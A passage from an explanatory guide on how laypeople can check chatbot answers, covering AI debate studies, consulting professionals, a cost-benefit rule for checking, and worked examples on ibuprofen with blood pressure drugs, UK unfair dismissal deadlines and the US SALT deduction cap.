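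The question writers had designed the questions to be hard to answer by searching. Whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin is much easier to look up, because hospitals and health services publish the answer in plain language. GPQA's result is more relevant to questions that require combining several technical facts, such as how a rare disease changes the usual treatment.

A layperson can also have two models argue and then judge between them, much as Goldman proposed for human experts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried this with ten little-known developments in science and technology, including the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over three rounds, one for a true statement and the other for a false one. People chose which statement they believed both before and after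 reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single copy argued for one statement, whether or not it was true, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is real, but it leaves people not far above the 50% they would score by guessing. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, and if all 92 had guessed, at least that many would have been right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started lower than the comparison group, so it had more room to improve. The single adviser, by design, argued for the false statement half the time. A good chatbot is right much more often than that, so the experiment doesn't show that arranging a debate works better than simply asking one.

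Readers' more confident judgments were more often right. Among people who had read a debate, including some who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with at least 75% confidence.

Earlier experiments, which Carro and colleagues summarise, suggest that debate helps most when the debaters can consult a text the judge can't see. Without that advantage, debate doesn't consistently beat letting judges answer alone. A layperson who asks two assistants to argue would therefore probably learn more by telling both to quote their sources, then looking up the quotations.

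### Asking a professional

A professional can ask about facts the person never mentioned to a chatbot, and doesn't seem to make all the same mistakes. In Bentegeac and colleagues' trial with kidney cases, doctors correctly answered many of the cases that GPT-5 got wrong. When patients seek a second opinion from another doctor, the diagnosis changes in about one case in seven.

A professional who asks the same chatbot no longer gives an independent opinion. Wu and colleagues cite research in which one in five American physicians routinely consulted language models for second opinions. It is reasonable to ask a doctor or lawyer whether they used one and what they checked themselves.

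#### What to bring

The professional's answer also depends on what the person brings, as the delayed diagnosis of bromide poisoning showed. Useful things to bring include:

- for a doctor or pharmacist, the packets of every medicine, supplement and remedy, a note of when each symptom began, past illnesses such as ulcers, and recent test results;
- for a lawyer, the whole contract or notice, all letters and messages about the dispute, and the date each one arrived;
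- for a tax preparer, last year's return, records of all income including cash and side work, and any letters from the tax authority;
- for a financial adviser, a list of savings, debts and existing pensions, and the date when the person will need the money.

A chatbot can help with this list. Before answering the woman who might be pregnant, GPT-4o suggested that she name her acne medicine, which was the most important missing fact. OpenBioLLM-70B, the other model in Ryan and colleagues' study, didn't prompt her for it, so a chatbot's list may have gaps.

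It helps to show a professional the exact question as well as the chatbot's answer, because they may notice at once that the question left something out. A printout might show, for example, that a patient who was told ibuprofen was fine never mentioned taking warfarin, which the professional could miss if the patient only reported the answer.

#### When to show the chatbot's answer

Showing a professional the AI's answer at the start could bias them towards it. Wrong suggestions may have swayed some doctors in Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated consultations. In the kidney trial, however, doctors answered before seeing GPT-5's suggestion, and wrong suggestions almost never led them to abandon a right answer.

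Answering before seeing the chatbot's answer doesn't fully protect a professional. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment also answered first, and citations still often misled them. None of these experiments compared the two orders on the same cases, so the argument for waiting to show a professional the chatbot's answer rests partly on the reasoning that someone who has already read it may repeat its errors instead of checking it independently.

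Patients should still tell the doctor what the chatbot said, because a correct suggestion can also fix a doctor's error, as it often did in the kidney trial. A patient can describe the problem, hear the doctor's view, and then ask, "A chatbot suggested this instead. What makes you think it's wrong?" But if the chatbot has warned that symptoms may need immediate care, the patient should mention that at once, since a delay could do more harm than a biased opinion.

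## How to check three answers, step by step

A check is worth making when it is likely to save more than it costs. The saving depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much the person would lose by acting on it, and how likely the check is to expose the mistake:

Check if: chance of error × loss × chance that the check catches the error > cost of checking

Suppose someone about to buy a £12 phone case asks a chatbot whether the shop would have to take it back if they changed their mind. If the answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and looking up the rule would catch 80% of mistakes, checking saves £1.92 on average (0.2 × £12 × 0.8). Checking takes fifteen minutes, which is worth £3 to someone who values their time at £12 an hour, so they may as well trust the chatbot.

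Suppose the question is about the deadline for a legal claim worth £4,000, after allowing for the chance of losing. Even if the answer has only a 5% chance of being wrong, a check that catches 90% of mistakes saves £180 on average, for the same £3 of time.

Nobody knows the exact chance that a particular answer is wrong, but we can also use the rule to find how high that chance must be for a check to be worthwhile. Checking the deadline is worthwhile if the chatbot gets more than one in 1,200 such questions wrong (£3 ÷ (£4,000 × 0.9)). For the phone case, it would have to be wrong about 31% of the time.

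Each further check is usually worth less. If the first check on the deadline reduces the expected loss from £200 to £20, a free phone call might still be worthwhile, but a solicitor who charges £150 would not be. If the first check instead leaves a 20% chance that the date is wrong, the expected loss is £800 and the solicitor is good value. A second chatbot is a weaker choice because it may make the same mistake as the first.

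### When to act before checking

The rule assumes that waiting does no harm. Someone with chest pain, a drooping face, slurred speech, severe trouble breathing or heavy bleeding should call the emergency number straight away, and so should someone in immediate danger of suicide. They should call before looking up any symptoms, even if a chatbot has reassured them.

The same approach is right when a deadline is close and acting early has little downside. A person who may have only days left to start a legal claim can take the first formal step today and work out the exact deadline afterwards.

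### Medicine: ibuprofen with a blood pressure drug

A 70-year-old asks a chatbot, "I take lisinopril for my blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for my knee this week?" Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood pressure drug. The person also takes hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic (a drug that makes the body pass more water), but doesn't mention it. This is easy to leave out because some tablets contain both drugs, and people may call them by the first name on the box.

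Suppose the chatbot replies that a few days of ibuprofen is fine at the dose on the packet, that it is best taken with food, and that it can raise blood pressure slightly. The answer also relies on an unstated fourth claim, that nothing else about this person changes the advice, and whether they should take ibuprofen depends on that claim.

The diuretic matters because all three drugs affect the pressure that the kidneys need to filter blood. Ibuprofen narrows the small vessels that carry blood into the kidney's filters. Lisinopril widens the vessels that carry it out. A diuretic reduces the fluid in the bloodstream, which also lowers the pressure. Together they can cause sudden kidney damage, especially in someone who is older, dehydrated or already has weak kidneys.

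#### Making the list

The first step is to list the medicines and past illnesses a pharmacist would need to know about. The list should give the active ingredients from the packets, not just the brand names, because some cold remedies contain ibuprofen. For this question, it should also mention kidney or heart problems and any recent vomiting or diarrhoea.

The person can then ask again in a new conversation: "I'm 70 and take lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure. What should I know before taking ibuprofen for my knee, and what else do you need to ask me?" A good answer will now warn that taking ibuprofen with these drugs can harm the kidneys. But chatbots don't reliably ask for missing facts, so the person has to list the relevant ones before asking.

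#### Reading the label and asking a pharmacist

The official information is on the ibuprofen packet. Under the standard American label, people should ask a doctor before using ibuprofen if they take a diuretic or have high blood pressure or kidney disease. This person takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, so the chatbot's answer of "fine" was not cautious enough, even for the question as they first asked it.

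The label shows that this person should not decide alone, but not whether they may take ibuprofen. A doctor might allow a few doses for someone with healthy kidneys and refuse them for someone whose last blood test was poor. The person therefore needs a professional, and a pharmacist is usually the quickest to reach. The pharmacist can look at the whole list, ask about kidney tests and ulcers, and suggest an alternative such as paracetamol.

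Until then, the safe decision is to avoid ibuprofen and keep taking the prescribed tablets. Someone who has taken ibuprofen with both drugs and is now vomiting, has diarrhoea or is passing very little urine should get medical advice the same day.

### Law: the deadline for an unfair dismissal claim

Suppose that on 5 December 2026, someone in Leeds asks a chatbot, "My employer sacked me without notice on 21 September and I've appealed to the company. How long do I have to claim unfair dismissal?" The chatbot replies that a new law has extended the limit to six months, so the deadline is 20 March 2027, and that the person should wait for the result of the appeal because the time limit is paused until then.

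The answer makes three claims that can be checked separately:

- the limit is now six months;
- the new limit covers this dismissal;
- an internal appeal stops the clock.

The first is true for most new claims. The second and third are false, and relying on either could make the person lose their claim. The decision depends mainly on the second, because it determines whether they have about two weeks left or more than three months.

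#### The page that settles it

The British government's guide, *Make a claim to an employment tribunal*, gives the current time limits for Great Britain. People usually have six months to claim if the problem happened on or after 1 October 2026, and three months if it happened earlier. For unfair dismissal, the period starts on the date the employment ended. Northern Ireland has a different process.

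Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes and tries to settle them, says the limit is three or six calendar months minus one day, ending at 11:59pm. Adding three months to 21 September and taking off a day gives 20 December 2026. Around the date of the change, a single day can move the deadline by about three months. If a job ended without notice on 30 September, the limit runs out on 29 December, but if it ended on 1 October, the limit runs out on 31 March 2027.

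Acas also contradicts the advice to wait, saying that grievance, disciplinary and appeal procedures don't change the time limit. Notifying Acas does pause the limit, but only if the person does so before it expires. The pause lasts until the end of early conciliation, in which an Acas conciliator talks to both sides separately to try to reach an agreement.

#### Why a real official page can still mislead

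Legislation is normally the highest authority on a legal question, but the online copy may be out of date. The table shows what four official pages contained at different times in 2026, and whether each would give the right limit for a dismissal before or after the change.

| Page and date | What it gave for most claims | Dismissed 21 September | Dismissed 5 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026), a government timetable, 15 April | New limits "no earlier than October 2026" | Doesn't settle it | Doesn't settle it |
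| *Employment Rights Act 1996*, section 111, 10 September | Three months | Right | Wrong |
| Acas' *Employment tribunal time limits*, 20 September | Three months minus a day, with a notice of the coming change | Right | Right only for someone who reads the notice |
| Acas's updated page, 18 November | Both limits, with the date of the change | Right | Right |

The copy of section 111 carried a warning that its editors had not yet applied some changes, and a chatbot might easily leave that warning out. The timetable also kept changing. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade first published it on 3 February, and *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026) lists nine updates between then and 22 October. A chatbot that relied on an older version could cite a real government source and still give the wrong date.

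The older text of the Act still shows why Acas subtracts a day from the time limit. It gives three months "beginning with" the date of termination, so the day of dismissal counts as the first day.

Notice periods can also complicate the time limit. If an employer gave notice on 15 September and the job ended on 13 October, Acas normally counts from 13 October. The six-month limit should then apply, but this is worth confirming.

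#### What the answer left out

The person asked the chatbot only about the deadline, so its answer didn't cover whether they can claim at all. An ordinary unfair dismissal claim has required two years' service. *Unfair dismissal rights*, a government page for businesses, explains that this falls to six months if the employment ends on or after 1 January 2027. Someone who lost their job in September after 14 months therefore can't use the shorter requirement, although some claims, such as discrimination, have no minimum period of service.

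The answer also left out interim relief, which can restore a person's job or pay while they wait for a decision. It is available only in some unfair dismissal cases, and the person has to apply within seven days of the dismissal. In this example, that deadline passed in September.

#### The decision

The person should notify Acas now, before 20 December. That is right whether the limit is three months or six, so they needn't resolve every doubt about the law first. They should have the facts ready, since the law firm Littler reports that new rules from 26 November require more information from people who notify Acas. Conciliation can still last up to 12 weeks.

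Acas runs a free helpline that can explain the time limits, but it warns that people may need legal advice to work out an exact date. They are most likely to need it when there were several incidents, when they also want to claim for discrimination, or when the two sides disagree about when the job ended.

A lawyer is also worth contacting quickly if the deadline has passed. Under section 111, a tribunal can accept a late unfair dismissal claim if it wasn't "reasonably practicable" to make it in time. According to Acas, tribunals enforce the time limits strictly in most cases, so a claimant can't count on a tribunal accepting a chatbot's mistake as an excuse.

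### Tax: deducting state and local taxes

A married couple in New Jersey ask a chatbot, "We paid $29,000 in state income tax and property tax. How much can we deduct on our federal return?" Suppose the chatbot replies that the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 limits their deduction to $10,000, and that they should take the standard deduction instead.

The 2017 law did set that limit, and the advice about the standard deduction would follow if the limit still applied. The decision depends on whether $10,000 is the limit for the couple's tax year and income, but they haven't said what year the return is for or how much they earned.

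The mistake is plausible because $10,000 was correct for years. According to Thomson Reuters, the limit was due to expire at the end of 2025, but a new law raised it to $40,000 for all of 2025. The limit then rises by 1% a year until 2029 and returns to $10,000 in 2030. President Trump signed the law on 4 July 2025, so most earlier text about the limit gives the old figure.

Human-edited sources have the same problem. A Thomson Reuters glossary entry still described the $10,000 rule in June 2026. *I paid over $10,000 in state and local taxes*, a help page from the tax software company OLT, applies the $10,000 limit to the 2025 tax year and lists three IRS publications as sources. It also states that "the retrieved context does not include direct references" to the limit, which suggests that an AI system wrote it. Another OLT page gives the correct limit of $40,000.

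#### Finding the right IRS page

The couple are preparing their 2026 return, which they will file in early 2027. Searching for the limit brings up several IRS pages, some of which would give them the wrong figure.

The IRS's *Topic no. 503, Deductible taxes* gives $40,000 without naming a tax year. The *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 1040)*, the form for itemised deductions, gives the same figure for 2025. The 2026 edition of *Form 1040-ES*, which people use to estimate their tax during the year, is the most misleading source because it has "2026" at the top but still contains the 2025 figures.

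The IRS's *Correction to state and local income tax deduction amount* settles the question. For 2026 the limit is $40,400, and it starts to fall once income exceeds $505,000. The IRS says it will not revise the form, so a chatbot could accurately quote an official document for the right year and still be wrong.

Above the income threshold, the 2025 instructions take 30% of the excess off the limit, which never falls below $10,000. Applying the same 30% to the 2026 figures gives these limits for a couple who file jointly:

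| Couple's income in 2026 | Correct limit | Limit using the figures printed in Form 1040-ES | Limit under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $240,000 | $40,400 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| $560,000 | $23,900 | $22,000 | $10,000 |
| $650,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The reduction for the couple earning $560,000 is 30% of $55,000, or $16,500. The old answer happens to be right for anyone earning more than about $606,000.

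The limit also depends on filing status. According to NC State Extension's *How the New SALT Cap Affects Income Taxes*, a single person gets the same limit as a couple who file together, and spouses who file separately each get half of it.

#### What the mistake would cost

Suppose the New Jersey couple earn $240,000, are both under 65, and have $12,000 of deductible mortgage interest. They can deduct all $29,000 of their state and local taxes, which brings their itemised deductions to $41,000. The standard deduction for 2026 is $32,200, so itemising lets them deduct $8,800 more. If their top tax rate is 22%, that saves them $1,936.

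If they used the chatbot's limit, their itemised deductions would seem to total only $22,000, so they would take the standard deduction and probably never notice the loss.

If the same couple had no mortgage or other deductions, the chatbot's mistake would cost them nothing. Their $29,000 would be less than the standard deduction, so they would take the standard deduction either way. Comparing the rough totals before looking up the exact limit can therefore save time.

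The couple also shouldn't copy their other deductions from last year. From 2026, people who itemise can deduct only the part of their charitable gifts that exceeds 0.5% of their income, so this couple couldn't deduct their first $1,200 of gifts.

#### When to use a professional

A couple with wages, a mortgage and an income well below $505,000 can probably rely on the IRS page and good tax software. They have more reason to consult a professional if they earn more than that, have excluded foreign income, or disagree about filing separately.

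Business owners have another reason to ask a tax professional. The Tax Adviser, a professional journal, notes that the 2025 law kept a workaround that lets certain businesses avoid the cap by paying state tax on their owners' behalf. A chatbot may give the right cap without mentioning this workaround. Most states let anyone prepare returns for money, so it is worth asking for a certified public accountant or an IRS-licensed enrolled agent.

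### A short checklist

1. If there are emergency symptoms, get help before checking anything. If a deadline may be close, take the first formal step now.
2. Collect the facts from packets, letters and tax forms, then ask again with all of them included.
3. Split the answer into separate claims, and find the one that would change what you do.
4. Ask what the answer assumes about you. The missing fact may be another medicine, a date or your income.
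5. Find the official page for your country and year. Look for the date it was last updated, and for any notice of changes or corrections.
6. If official pages disagree, look for a newer one that explains the difference, or choose a step that is safe under both.
7. Ask a professional if the official page tells you to, if your situation doesn't fit it, or if you couldn't undo a mistake.
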